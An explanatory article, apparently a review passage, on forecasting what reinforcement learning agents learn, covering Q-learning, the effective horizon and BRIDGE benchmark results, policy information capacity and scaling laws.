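# Predicting what a reinforcement learning agent will learn from its training

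## What an agent learns, and what it would mean to predict it

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program to make decisions by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts in an environment, such as a video game, a simulated robot's surroundings or a conversation with a user. It receives numbers, called rewards, for what it does, and a learning algorithm adjusts it so that it learns to choose actions that lead to more reward. People design the environment, the reward and the algorithm. They do not specify the resulting behaviour directly, and mostly find out what it is by running the training and watching. How much of the behaviour they could have predicted is an open question, and the answer depends a good deal on which part of it one asks about.

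The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, wants better predictions of what a model will learn. *Learning Theory*, an AISI research agenda, explains that developers control only a few things, including the network's architecture, the learning rate and the choice of data, and that these shape what the network becomes over millions of small updates. AISI would like to forecast, for example, which learning-rate schedule will lead a model to behave harmfully, so that developers can step in before the harm happens and before they have spent the money. Without a theory that makes such forecasts possible, AISI argues, the field is "essentially building AGI through trial-and-error", where AGI means artificial general intelligence, a system about as capable as a person in every area.

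### A corridor with five cells

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025), an overview of the field, introduces the basic ideas with a very small environment, a vertical corridor of five cells. The top cell is a dead end, the bottom cell is the goal, and between them are cells 1, 2 and 3, numbered from the top. The agent's position is the *state*, and in each state the agent has two *actions*, up and down. Stepping into the goal earns a reward of 1, and every other step earns 0. An *episode*, one run from start to finish, ends when the agent enters either end cell.

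A *policy* is the rule by which an agent turns what it observes into actions. "Always go down" and "toss a coin" are both policies. The *return* is the total reward the agent collects in one episode. Designers often discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor γ (gamma) for each step of delay. An agent that starts in cell 1 and walks straight down collects its reward on the third step, after two steps of delay, so with γ at 0.9 its return is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

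The *Q-function* gives the expected return from taking a given action in a given state and then following a given policy. For the best policy in the corridor, it has six values, calculated here with and without discounting.

| Cell | Up, γ = 0.9 | Down, γ = 0.9 | Up, γ = 1 | Down, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (beside the dead end) | 0 | 0.81 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 (beside the goal) | 0.81 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

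With γ at 0.9, an agent that has these numbers can walk straight to the goal by picking the larger one in each row. Without discounting, up and down tie in cells 2 and 3. An agent that goes down from cell 1 but chooses between them with equal probability in the other two cells may wander for a while, but it eventually reaches the goal and collects a return of 1, the same as the agent that walks straight there. This is common, and Murphy notes that one problem can have several optimal policies, all with the same values.

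An agent that does not know the corridor has to estimate the numbers from experience. The classic method is Q-learning. The agent starts with a table of zeros, and after each step it corrects one entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

Here $s$ is the state the agent was in, $a$ the action it took, $r$ the reward it got and $s'$ the state where it landed. The learning rate η sets how far the entry moves towards its new target. With η = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the first step from cell 3 into the goal raises the entry for that step from 0 to 0.5. The next time the agent steps from cell 2 down to cell 3, the target is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the entry for that step rises to 0.225. Information about the goal spreads backwards in this way, one cell at a time. Designers usually have the agent take a random action a small fraction of the time so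 that it keeps trying things.

### The algorithms and the test environments

A table that works for five cells does not work for a video game, so a neural network replaces it. The network takes the observation as input and computes either Q-values or action probabilities. Much of the experimental work uses one of three algorithms to train such networks.

DQN (deep Q-network) is Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table. Mnih and colleagues introduced it in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013). Their agent took raw screen pixels as input and trained on random samples of its stored past steps.

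PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the policy directly, raising the probability of actions that turned out better than average. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) added a limit to discourage large changes in a single update. Once an action's new probability differs from its old one by more than a set ratio, moving it further no longer improves the training objective.

SAC (soft actor-critic) trains an actor network that chooses actions and a critic network that estimates their value. In *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018), the actor maximises reward while acting as randomly as it can, which keeps it exploring. A follow-up, *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018), lists the reuse of old data as another of SAC's main components. DQN also reuses old data, whereas PPO learns from data the current policy has just collected.

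Researchers mostly test these algorithms on a few shared sets of environments. One set is the Atari games, from an early home console. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) describes software that lets learning programs play hundreds of them. The agent sees the screen and the score and presses the buttons. One popular variant, Atari 100K, allows only 100,000 steps in each of 26 games, which is about two hours of play according to *Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

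MuJoCo is a physics simulator. In its standard tasks, the agent controls a jointed body, such as a two-legged walker or a four-legged "ant", and earns reward for running forward. The actions are the forces at each joint, which vary continuously, unlike button presses.

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe et al., 2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 games for measuring both how fast agents learn and how well they generalise. A program generates the levels at random, varying the layout, the artwork and where things appear. Researchers usually train agents on 200 levels and test them on the full range.

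Finally, MiniGrid is a family of small grid worlds with walls, doors, keys and goal squares. According to an appendix to *BabyAI* (2018), the agent gets a reward only if it succeeds within a step limit. For example, the DoorKey task in *Heterogeneous Adversarial Play in Interactive Environments* (2025) requires the agent to pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a green square. MiniGrid is the most similar of these to the corridor, and people can often inspect every state of a small grid by hand.

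### Why the reward does not settle the outcome

Knowing the reward is not always enough to predict what an agent will learn, because the agent may not end up doing what earns the most reward. When Q-values are stored in a table, Q-learning is proven to converge to the optimal Q-function if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace.

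The condition about visiting every state matters most. Suppose that every episode in the corridor starts in cell 3, that the agent steps down on its first try, and that the designer has switched off random exploration. From then on the agent walks straight into the goal every time and earns a perfect return. But it has never visited cell 1, so both entries for that cell are still zero. If someone placed the agent there, whether it went up or down would depend on how the programmer chose to break ties.

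In a video game, nearly every state is like cell 1. A screen of 84 by 84 pixels, the size common in Atari experiments, can take roughly $10^{17000}$ forms in 256 shades of grey. The game can produce only a tiny fraction of them, but an Atari 100K agent gets only 100,000 steps in which to see any. The network has to extrapolate to the screens the agent never sees.

The theorem also does not apply to networks. Changing one entry in a table does not affect the others, but changing a network's weights changes its estimates everywhere, including the targets it is training towards, and Q-learning can then diverge. Murphy reports that methods that adjust the policy directly provably converge for many common kinds of policy, but only to a local optimum, meaning a policy that no small change would improve, and there may be many such optima.

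So a network trained on limited experience can learn any of many policies that earn the same return in training. AISI notes that, for neural networks in general, infinitely many functions fit the training data and diverge elsewhere. Which one a network learns depends on the *inductive bias*, the tendency of an architecture and algorithm to find some solutions rather than others that fit equally well. Even the inductive bias may not determine the result, since runs with identical architectures can reach different kinds of solutions, some memorising the data and some generalising from it. In reinforcement learning, unlike in training on a fixed dataset, the agent's actions also determine what it sees next. The data therefore shift as the policy improves, and two agents that differ slightly early on can later learn from quite different experience.

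The algorithm can even change which agent counts as best. SAC adds a randomness bonus to the reward. In the corridor without discounting, that bonus makes the coin-tossing agent strictly better than the one that walks straight to the goal, although the reward function is unchanged.

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, attribute part of the difficulty to how the field thinks, because researchers have a standard mathematical model of an environment but not of an agent. The environment model is the Markov decision process, in which the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. An optimal policy is derived from the environment and describes what a perfect agent would do, which can differ from what a particular network will do after a particular amount of training with PPO. The optimal policy is still a sensible first guess when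 training is long and covers the situations that matter, but the guess gets worse as either condition fails.

### Four things one might predict

"What will the agent learn?" covers several questions. One is whether the agent will solve the task, meaning that it reaches a high return in the environment where it trains. To predict this, researchers have proposed measures of a task's difficulty, such as the effective horizon. This is roughly how many steps ahead one must search exhaustively, with random play after that, to find the best next action.

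We might also want to predict how many environment steps and how much computation the training will take. The number of steps an algorithm needs to reach a stated level of performance is its *sample complexity*. A guarantee of eventual success may not limit this number. For example, the convergence theorem for Q-learning guarantees that the table of values converges to the correct values in the limit, but doesn't bound how long that takes. When the budget is limited, whether an agent succeeds depends on how much training it needs, since an agent that would succeed after a billion steps will fail if the money runs out after 25 million.

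What an agent learns also includes how it behaves *out of distribution*, in situations that its training distribution (the range of situations it meets in training, with their frequencies) does not contain. Success in training reveals surprisingly little about this behavior. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, points out that DQN used the same architecture and training procedure on every Atari game, yet a network trained on one game could not play another well. That kind of failure is easy to spot, but agents can also stay competent while pursuing the wrong goal. In CoinRun, a Procgen game, agents that had always found the coin at the far end of the level still ran to the end after experimenters moved the coin.

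The last question is what the network represents internally, such as whether it encodes the coin's position or a plan several moves ahead. Behaviour does not determine this, since two networks can choose the same action in every tested state but compute it in different ways. Knowing what a network represents is also not enough to determine its behaviour, because it may encode the coin's position without using it to decide where to move.

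People easily confuse these questions, often when they talk about "performance". Haarnoja and colleagues, for instance, report that SAC achieves very similar performance across random *seeds*, the numbers that fix the random choices in a training run. This is good evidence that the return is predictable, but it doesn't show whether the agents behave alike. One should check, because agents can have equal returns and different habits, as the two in the undiscounted corridor did.

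### What counts as a successful prediction

Almost any outcome seems explainable after it has happened. AISI complains that most current explanations of why language models fail outside their training distribution are "post-hoc stories", such as that the model relied on a brittle shortcut, rather than quantitative theories that could have predicted the failure.

Predictions therefore need to meet a stricter standard. The forecaster works only from the setup, which is the environment, reward, algorithm, network and length of training. The test uses runs or environments that were not used to fit the forecasting method. The forecast also has to beat a simple baseline. If nine in ten agents solve their tasks, predicting success every time is right 90% of the time without using any information about the environments. For behaviour out of distribution, a natural baseline is to predict that the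 agent will behave exactly as it did in training. Some forecasts also use small pilot runs or the early part of the run itself. These can be very useful, but the claim is weaker because they rely on more than the setup.

The right measure for scoring a forecast depends on what it predicts. *Rank correlation* scores forecasts that put things in order, such as games from easiest to hardest. It is 1 if the predicted order matches the true one, −1 if it is exactly reversed, and around 0 if the two are unrelated. If a forecast ranks five games correctly except for swapping two neighbours, the common Spearman version gives 0.9. Rank correlation uses only the order, so a forecast that is wrong by a factor of ten about every game's training time can still score 1.

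*AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) applies when a forecaster scores cases that have yes-or-no outcomes. It is the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" case has a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" case. Guessing yields 0.5 and perfect separation yields 1. For example, if three agents solve their tasks and two fail, there are six pairs of one success and one failure. If the forecast gives the success the higher score in five of those pairs, the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Unlike plain accuracy, AUROC can't be raised above 0.5 by answering "yes" every time. A high AUROC does not mean that the scores are accurate probabilities, because halving every score would leave it unchanged.

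*KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence) compares two probability distributions, for example the actions an agent takes and the actions someone predicted:

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_a p(a)\,\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

Here $p$ is what the agent does and $q$ is the prediction. If the two agree, the divergence is zero. If the agent goes left 90% of the time and the prediction was 50%, the divergence is about 0.37. Swapping the two changes the value to about 0.51, because the divergence is not symmetric. It is infinite if the prediction gave zero probability to something the agent sometimes does. For policies, the divergence is normally averaged over many states, and the choice of states can determine the result. Averaged over the states seen in training, the divergence between two policies can be close to zero even if they disagree in every other state.

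## Predicting whether an agent will solve its task

An agent that wanders at random in the five-cell corridor soon reaches the goal, but in most environments an agent has to get many actions right in a row before it earns any reward. Suppose it has $A$ actions to choose from at each step and an episode lasts $T$ steps (the *horizon*). In the worst case, only one of the $A^T$ possible sequences of actions earns a reward, and the agent can only look for it by trying sequences one after another. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) proves that for any algorithm there is an environment where the algorithm needs about $T \times A^T/2$ steps to have an even chance of finding an optimal policy. With three actions and 50 steps, that is more than $10^{25}$ steps.

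Although DQN and PPO explore largely at random, they often succeed within a few million steps in one environment but fail completely in another with a similar number of states and actions. The worst-case formula can't distinguish these cases because it contains only $A$ and $T$. A useful forecast needs a number that depends on the particular environment.

Theorists had proposed several numbers for predicting whether an agent will solve its task, but had mostly checked them in toy environments. Calculating them exactly requires a complete table of the environment's states, and for many popular games nobody knew how many states there were.

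### 155 environments with complete state tables

Laidlaw and colleagues built these tables for 155 environments and called the collection BRIDGE. Of these, 67 come from Atari games, 55 from Procgen levels and 33 from MiniGrid. For each environment, a program tried every action in every state it could reach and recorded the reward and the next state. The largest tables have tens of millions of states.

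To keep the tables to that size, the researchers cut episodes to between 10 and 200 steps. In most of the Atari games the agent acts only twice per second of play, so the shortest episodes cover about five seconds. Some games appear several times with different episode lengths. Every environment is also deterministic: it always starts in the same state, and the same action in the same state always has the same result.

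The researchers then trained PPO and DQN in each environment for up to five million steps. They ran each algorithm with two settings and five seeds per setting, and used the median over seeds for the better setting. An environment counted as solved only if the agent reached the highest possible return. PPO solved 95 of the 155 environments and DQN solved 117.

### Acting greedily on random play

With a full table one can calculate the Q-function of any policy, including one that picks actions uniformly at random. In the undiscounted corridor, with no limit on episode length, the values of going up and going down before acting at random are 0 and 0.5 in cell 1, 0.25 and 0.75 in cell 2, and 0.5 and 1 in cell 3. An agent that always picks the action with the larger value walks straight to the goal, so it could learn to act perfectly just by estimating what happens when it acts randomly.

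This turns out to be common. In 104 of the 155 environments, acting greedily on the random policy's Q-values is optimal. The property also goes along with PPO's success:

| Greedy on random play is optimal? | PPO solves it | PPO does not solve it |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 80 | 24 |
| No | 15 | 36 |

If we predict that PPO will succeed exactly when the property holds, we are right in 116 environments (75%), compared with 95 (61%) if we always predict success. Checking the property involves no training.

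*Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (Karwowski and Douglas, 2025) gives an example of how the property can fail. A runner chooses between a ridge trail and a forest trail, each of which later forks. On the ridge, one fork leads quickly to the finish and the other into a chasm. In the forest, both forks give a 3/4 chance of success. A runner who picks forks at random succeeds half the time on the ridge and three quarters of the time in the forest, so the forest looks better. But a runner who will choose the right fork should take the ridge.

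The 104 cases are also a little less surprising than they look. In every MiniGrid environment in BRIDGE, the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal, so the random policy's Q-value is its chance of reaching the goal, which is above zero whenever the goal is still reachable. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that acting greedily on these values is always optimal. All 33 MiniGrid environments therefore have the property by construction, while 71 of the other 122 environments have it. The chance of reaching the goal may still be tiny, and an agent would then need a huge number of random episodes to notice it, so a measure of difficulty also has to count those episodes.

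### GORP and the effective horizon

To count them, Laidlaw and colleagues designed a deliberately simple algorithm called GORP (Greedy Over Random Policy). It has two settings, a lookahead depth $k$ and a number of episodes $m$, and it works out the agent's actions one step at a time:

1. At the current step, list every possible sequence of $k$ actions.
2. For each sequence, play $m$ episodes. In each one, repeat the actions already chosen for earlier steps, play the sequence, and then act at random until the episode ends. Average the reward collected from the current step onwards.
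3. Find the sequence with the highest average and keep only its first action.
4. Move to the next step and repeat, until all $T$ steps have an action.

With $k = 1$, GORP estimates the random policy's Q-values and acts greedily on them. With $k = 2$, it would solve the mountain race, because it evaluates "ridge, then the good fork" as a single sequence, which always succeeds.

The formal version uses Q-value iteration (QVI). Start with the random policy's Q-function, $Q^1$, and improve it by one step of lookahead at a time:

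$$Q^{i+1}_t(s,a) = R(s,a) + \max_{a'} Q^i_{t+1}(s',a')$$

Here $R(s,a)$ is the reward for the action, $s'$ is the state it leads to, and $t$ is the step of the episode. An environment is *k-QVI-solvable* if every policy that acts greedily on $Q^k$ is optimal. The corridor is 1-QVI-solvable and the mountain race is 2-QVI-solvable. Nearly all BRIDGE environments are k-QVI-solvable for very small $k$.

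It is easy to count what GORP costs. It chooses $T$ actions, tries $A^k$ sequences for each, and plays $m$ episodes of $T$ steps per sequence, for a total of $T^2A^km$ steps. Let $m_k$ be the smallest $m$ that gives GORP at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. Since $m_k$ equals $A^{\log_A m_k}$, we can move it into the exponent:

$$H_k = k + \log_A m_k, \qquad H = \min_k H_k, \qquad \text{sample complexity of GORP} = T^2A^H$$

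If there are three actions and GORP needs nine episodes per action with $k = 1$, the effective horizon $H$ is $1 + \log_3 9 = 3$, because looking ahead exhaustively for two more steps would also take nine episodes per action. $H$ is never more than $T$, since GORP could always try every full-length sequence once.

The number of episodes depends mostly on the *gap*, the difference in value between the best action and the next best. When the gap is small, GORP needs precise averages to tell the two apart. If all rewards are nonnegative and the environment is k-QVI-solvable, then

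$$H_k \le k + \max_{t,s,a}\, \log_A\!\left(\frac{Q^k_t(s,a)\,V^*_t(s)}{\Delta^k_t(s)^2}\right) + \log_A\!\big(6\ln(2TA^k)\big)$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap, $V^*$ is the best return still available, and the maximum covers the states that optimal policies visit. The gap enters as a square, so halving it means four times as many episodes.

### Sparse, dense and delayed rewards

The formula matches common experience about which rewards are easy to learn from. In the environment where a single sequence of actions earns a reward of 1, a random player who has taken the correct first action succeeds with probability $1/A^{T-1}$. The gap is equally small, so $H$ is about $T$, which is the worst case.

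Suppose instead that each correct action immediately earns a reward of 1 and that one mistake ends all further rewards. The gap at the first step is then at least 1. If we ignore constants and smaller terms, $H$ is about $1 + \log_A T$, which is 4.6 for three actions ($A = 3$) and 50 steps ($T = 50$).

Delaying all of those rewards to the end of the episode does not change $H$. GORP plays every episode to the end, so its averages include the late rewards even though it searches exhaustively only one step ahead.

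The first 50 steps of Freeway, an Atari game with three actions, are 1-QVI-solvable, and the formula gives an effective horizon of at most 10.2. The bound is then $50^2 \times 3^{10.2}$, or about $1.8 \times 10^8$ steps. PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 1.5 million, so the bound is more than a hundred times too high. The worst-case figure is about $10^{17}$ times higher than the bound.

Some of this slack comes from the formula, which uses the hardest state on any optimal path even if GORP almost never reaches it. For their comparisons, Laidlaw and colleagues used a tighter numerical method that tracks the probability of a mistake from step to step. For a small empty room in MiniGrid with a limit of 100 steps, a simple formula gives 8.52 and the numerical method gives less than 1.64, which lowers the bound from roughly 120 million training steps to 60,000.

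### How well the effective horizon predicts PPO and DQN

PPO and DQN work quite differently from GORP, so it isn't obvious that the number of samples GORP needs should predict how many they need. Laidlaw and colleagues give a partial argument that it should. They describe two variants of GORP, one that follows a policy gradient as PPO does and one that fits Q-values as DQN does, and prove similar bounds for both. But the variants are much simpler than PPO and DQN, so the main evidence has to come from experiments.

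The researchers compared the effective horizon with four other bounds. The first is the worst-case formula. The second uses the *covering length*, the number of random episodes needed for an even chance of having tried every action in every state. The third uses the *effective planning window*, which is how far ahead an agent needs to look if it ignores all rewards beyond that point. The fourth, called the UCB bound, is the number of states times $A$ times $T$. It holds for an algorithm that deliberately seeks out what it has not tried, and is named after the "upper confidence bounds" that such algorithms use.

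In the table below, the rank correlation covers only environments that the algorithm solved. The error factor is the median ratio between the bound and the actual number of steps, taking the larger divided by the smaller. AUROC measures how well the bound separates environments that the algorithm solved from those it did not.

| Predictor | PPO: rank correlation | PPO: error factor | PPO: AUROC | DQN: rank correlation | DQN: error factor | DQN: AUROC |
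|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0.24 | 72 billion | 0.57 | 0.15 | 55 billion | 0.67 |
| Covering length | 0.35 | 6.3 million | 0.78 | 0.27 | 3.9 million | 0.86 |
| Planning window | 0.69 | 110,000 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 80,000 | 0.88 |
| UCB | 0.26 | 20 | 0.68 | 0.31 | 31 | 0.67 |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 31 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 67 | 0.92 |
| The other algorithm's actual training time | 0.77 | 2.3 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 2.3 | 0.86 |

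The effective horizon is the best of the five bounds at ranking environments and at separating successes from failures. The most informative comparison is the bottom row, which ranks the environments for PPO by how long DQN took to train in each one. That ranking has a correlation of 0.77 and requires training DQN in every environment, while the effective horizon has a correlation of 0.81 and requires no training.

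It is much worse at predicting the number of steps. The UCB bound is closer on average, though it ranks the environments badly. An error factor of 31 is the difference between an afternoon and about a week of computing, which is too large for setting a compute budget. Developers more often set budgets using scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to small training runs.

The effective horizon's advantage over the other bounds also depends on the algorithm. With the best cut-off, it correctly classifies 86% of environments for both PPO and DQN. Always predicting success is correct for 61% of environments with PPO and 75% with DQN. For DQN, the covering length and the planning window both reach 85%. The researchers chose each cut-off on the same environments they scored, so these accuracies are probably a little high.

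A more serious worry is that Laidlaw and colleagues tested the effective horizon on BRIDGE, the same environments in which they discovered the greedy property it is built around. The formula has no fitted constants, which limits how far they could have tailored it to these environments, but a new set of games would have been a stronger test.

The researchers also ran one experiment outside the dataset, on seven Atari games with episodes of up to 27,000 steps. These games are too large for state tables, so the researchers could not calculate the effective horizon and instead compared the algorithms directly over 50 million steps. GORP did better than both PPO and DQN in two games and better than one of them in another three. That such a crude algorithm can compete with PPO and DQN suggests that the same property matters in longer games, though the experiment doesn't predict which games PPO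 will solve.

### Predicting the effect of a changed reward

Designers often want to know whether a change to the setup will help. A common change is *reward shaping*, which adds rewards for intermediate progress. In potential-based shaping, the designer gives each state a score, such as minus the distance to the goal, and adds the change in score to the reward at each step. Potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

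Laidlaw and colleagues made 77 shaped versions of the MiniGrid environments, with extra rewards for approaching the goal, opening doors or picking up objects. They compared the predicted and actual changes in training time wherever the algorithm had solved both the original and shaped versions.

| Predictor | PPO: correlation | PPO: error factor | DQN: correlation | DQN: error factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
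| Effective horizon | 0.48 | 2.4 | 0.35 | 12 |
| Planning window | 0.20 | 2.1 | 0.70 | 12 |
| Bounds that ignore the reward | 0.00 | 1.3 | 0.00 | 1.9 |

They conclude that the effective horizon does well for both algorithms, but I would read the table more cautiously. The effective horizon has the higher correlation for PPO, but the planning window's correlation is twice as high for DQN. The last row, on reward shaping, is another reason for caution. The other three bounds don't depend on the reward, so they always predict that shaping will change nothing, and that prediction was typically closer than the effective horizon's or the planning window's. Shaping usually changed training time by less than a factor of two, while the effective horizon seems to have predicted much larger changes.

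The researchers also tried starting PPO from an already trained policy in 82 environments. For Atari, this policy imitated human players, and for Procgen it came from training on other levels. They adapted the effective horizon by replacing random play with play by the starting policy. They report that the adapted version accurately predicted the change in training time, whereas the covering length was far off.

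### Environments with randomness

An agent can solve a deterministic environment by memorising a list of actions, but if chance affects what happens, it has to respond to the state it actually reaches. Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, tested this case by adding "sticky actions" to BRIDGE. At each step, the environment has a 25% chance of repeating the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one.

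GORP no longer works here because it must return to exactly the same state many times to compute its averages. The researchers replaced it with SQIRL (shallow Q-iteration via reinforcement learning), which uses a neural network to predict values in states it may see only once. For each step of the episode, SQIRL plays $m$ episodes, following the policy it has learned for earlier steps and acting randomly afterwards. It trains a network to predict the return from random play starting $k-1$ steps later. It then works backwards to the current step, training at each step on the reward plus the best predicted value of the next state, and picks the action with the highest predicted value.

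The effective horizon also needs a new definition, since the old one depended on GORP. If the total reward lies between 0 and 1, and $\Delta_k$ is the smallest gap in $Q^k$ anywhere in the environment, the stochastic version is the minimum over $k$ of

$$\bar H_k = k + \log_A\frac{1}{\Delta_k^2}$$

for values of $k$ at which the environment is k-QVI-solvable. With three actions, $k = 1$ and a gap of 0.1, this gives 5.2. A gap of 0.01 gives 9.4.

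The greedy property mostly held after randomness was added. In more than half of the sticky-action environments, always choosing the action with the highest expected return, assuming random play afterward, got at least 95% of the way from the lowest possible return to the optimal one. SQIRL solved 85% of the environments that both PPO and DQN solved, and none of those where both failed.

These results support the idea that PPO and DQN succeed for much the same reason as SQIRL, but they are less useful for forecasting. Predicting PPO's success from SQIRL's requires a training run with SQIRL, and SQIRL failed in some environments where PPO or DQN succeeded.

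### Continuous control

MuJoCo's actions are continuous, so one cannot list every action sequence. Furuta, Matsushima and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Information Capacity*, had earlier suggested a measure that works for such tasks. They run many policy networks with random weights for many episodes each, without training them. If some networks reliably get higher returns than others, a learning algorithm can use the returns to tell which weights are better, but returns that vary as much within one network as between networks give it little information.

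*Policy information capacity* (PIC) expresses this as the mutual information between the return $R$ and the network's weights $\Theta$:

$$I(R;\Theta) = \mathcal{H}(R) - \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\mathcal{H}(R \mid \Theta = \theta)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$ is entropy, a measure of unpredictability, not the effective horizon. The first term is large when returns vary a lot overall, and the second is small when each network's own returns are consistent.

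A variant, *policy-optimal information capacity* (POIC), replaces the return with a yes-or-no variable for whether the episode was optimal. An episode with return $r$ counts as optimal with probability $\exp((r - r_{max})/\eta)$, where $r_{max}$ is the maximum return and $\eta$ sets how strict the test is. If half of the random networks always succeed and the other half always fail, POIC is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. If every network instead succeeds in a random half of its episodes, the overall success rate is the same but POIC is zero, because the choice of network doesn't affect the chance of success.

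Furuta and colleagues tested the measures on 12 control tasks, including four with MuJoCo bodies. They measured how easy each task was by averaging scores across many algorithms and settings. POIC had a Pearson correlation of 0.81 with this average, while a simpler measure, the variance of the random networks' returns, had a correlation of 0.37. PIC was less successful, perhaps because it does not distinguish between control over high returns and control over low ones.

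With only 12 tasks, 0.81 is a rough figure, and a standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.43 to 0.94. Although the estimates required no training, they took a lot of computation. The researchers sampled 56,000 random networks per task and ran each for 1,000 episodes. That is 56 million episodes per task, far more experience than many training runs use. Smaller samples might be enough, and random episodes are easy to run in parallel.

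They also tried 16 reward functions on two tasks where the agent has to reach a target. Both measures correlated positively with PPO's performance after 500,000 steps. As they point out, the measures indicate only how easy a reward is to maximise, so a designer still has to check that maximising it produces the intended result.

The measures also describe only the region around untrained networks, but learning may be easy at first and get stuck later, or the reverse. Furuta and colleagues list this among the main weaknesses of their method. They had not tried the method on tasks with image input, such as Atari.

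### Why random play predicts so much

It is odd that random play should predict the success of a trained PPO agent, which does not act at random. Karwowski and Douglas propose an explanation in which an agent favours whichever action most often leads to success, given how it has behaved so far. At first it behaves randomly, so it makes the same mistake as in the mountain race and prefers the forest. Its current choice does not take into account how it will choose later, a mismatch they call *incoherence*.

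Retraining the agent on its own behaviour gradually removes the mismatch. In the mountain race, the runner starts by choosing each trail half the time. After one round of retraining, it takes the ridge only 40% of the time, but it now always takes the good fork there. The ridge therefore succeeds every time, and the runner takes it 47% of the time after the next round and 54% after the round that follows. Karwowski and Douglas prove that the return never falls during this process, and that the policy converges to an optimal one if the agent starts with some chance of taking every action.

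If PPO behaves anything like this, misleading random play should delay success rather than prevent it. That would fit the 15 BRIDGE environments that PPO solved even though acting greedily on random play was not optimal. The forecast would then also depend on the training budget, and some of the runs that failed at five million steps would succeed with more training.

The evidence for the link is still limited. In 140 small random environments, the correlation between incoherence and an estimate of the effective horizon was 0.24, with a confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.39. Incoherence correlated somewhat more strongly (0.40) with how often the greedy choice based on random play differed from the optimal one. The largest of these environments had 122 states, and none of the experiments involved a neural network.

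Another recent result concerns the algorithm's settings, which the effective horizon does not include. PPO evaluates an action by combining the rewards that followed it with its own estimate of later rewards. The *bootstrap horizon* is roughly how far ahead it uses actual rewards before the estimate takes over. *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (2026) derives a formula for how this setting affects learning in a small control problem where the agent cannot see the whole state. The researchers fixed their decision rules in advance, then trained PPO for ten million steps with five seeds per configuration. The shortfall in what the agents learned appeared and disappeared as the bootstrap horizon changed, as the formula predicted.

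This is a good example of a forecast made before the runs, although it covers only one small problem. The details of the code may also matter, since agents that saw the last 32 observations in an earlier implementation reached the best achievable result at one of the settings after less training. The effective horizon depends only on the environment, so it is the same whatever the bootstrap horizon and cannot explain why DQN solved 22 more BRIDGE environments than PPO.

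### What the effective horizon leaves out

The biggest practical obstacle is that an exact forecast requires the full state table, and anyone who has that table can calculate an optimal policy from it directly, without reinforcement learning. The exact forecast is therefore available only where nobody needs to train an agent. For larger environments, one could run GORP or SQIRL as a pilot, but pilot runs allow only a weaker kind of prediction.

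The effective horizon also leaves out generalisation, as Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge. A network that learns to dodge one enemy may dodge the next without further practice, and would then learn faster than GORP, which works out every step separately. Using a network can also make learning harder. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025), which studies agents that learn from a fixed dataset, points out that even with perfect Q-values, a policy network still has to learn which action is best in each state. When the goal is distant, the mapping from states to best actions can be very complicated, since it may depend on the layout of the whole environment.

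Finally, a low effective horizon predicts only that the agent will find some optimal policy in its training environment. BRIDGE treats each Procgen level as a separate environment, including several levels of CoinRun. A low effective horizon for one of these CoinRun levels is a reason to expect that PPO will learn to reach the coin. But a policy that heads for the coin and one that runs to the end of the level earn the same return there, and the effective horizon doesn't indicate which one PPO will learn.

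## Predicting how much data and computation training needs

Estimates of training time based on the effective horizon are too rough for setting a compute budget, so developers usually rely on *scaling laws*. They train at several small sizes, fit a formula to the results and extrapolate it to the size they want.

Most scaling laws are power laws, of the form $y = ax^b$. On a graph with logarithmic axes, a power law is a straight line with slope $b$, so fitting one mostly means finding the best line through the pilot runs. Suppose the best batch size (the number of steps the algorithm learns from in one update) is 100 for a run of $10^{14}$ arithmetic operations, 250 for $10^{15}$ and 625 for $10^{16}$. Each tenfold increase in computation multiplies the batch size by 2.5, so $b$ is about 0.4, and the forecast for $10^{17}$ operations is about 1,560.

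To test a scaling formula, researchers can fit it to the smaller runs and compare its forecast with the results of the largest ones. This is a better test than how closely the formula fits the pilot runs, because several curves can pass near the same points and diverge at larger scales. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) argues that any scaling study should centre on this comparison, and that earlier work on reinforcement learning lacked it.

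### Why return is hard to extrapolate

Scaling laws first became popular for language models, where researchers used them to predict the model's average error on the next piece of text. That error falls smoothly as training grows, but an agent's return may not change smoothly, because it depends on how the designer assigns rewards. If a game gives one point for each coin and a thousand for the treasure behind a locked door, the return rises slowly for a long time and then jumps when the agent learns to open the door. Researchers can't predict the size of the jump from the early part of the curve.

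Board games avoid this problem because players have Elo ratings, which depend only on who beats whom. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) found that the rating of AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing against itself, rose predictably with training computation. This scaling law also changed predictably with the size of the game.

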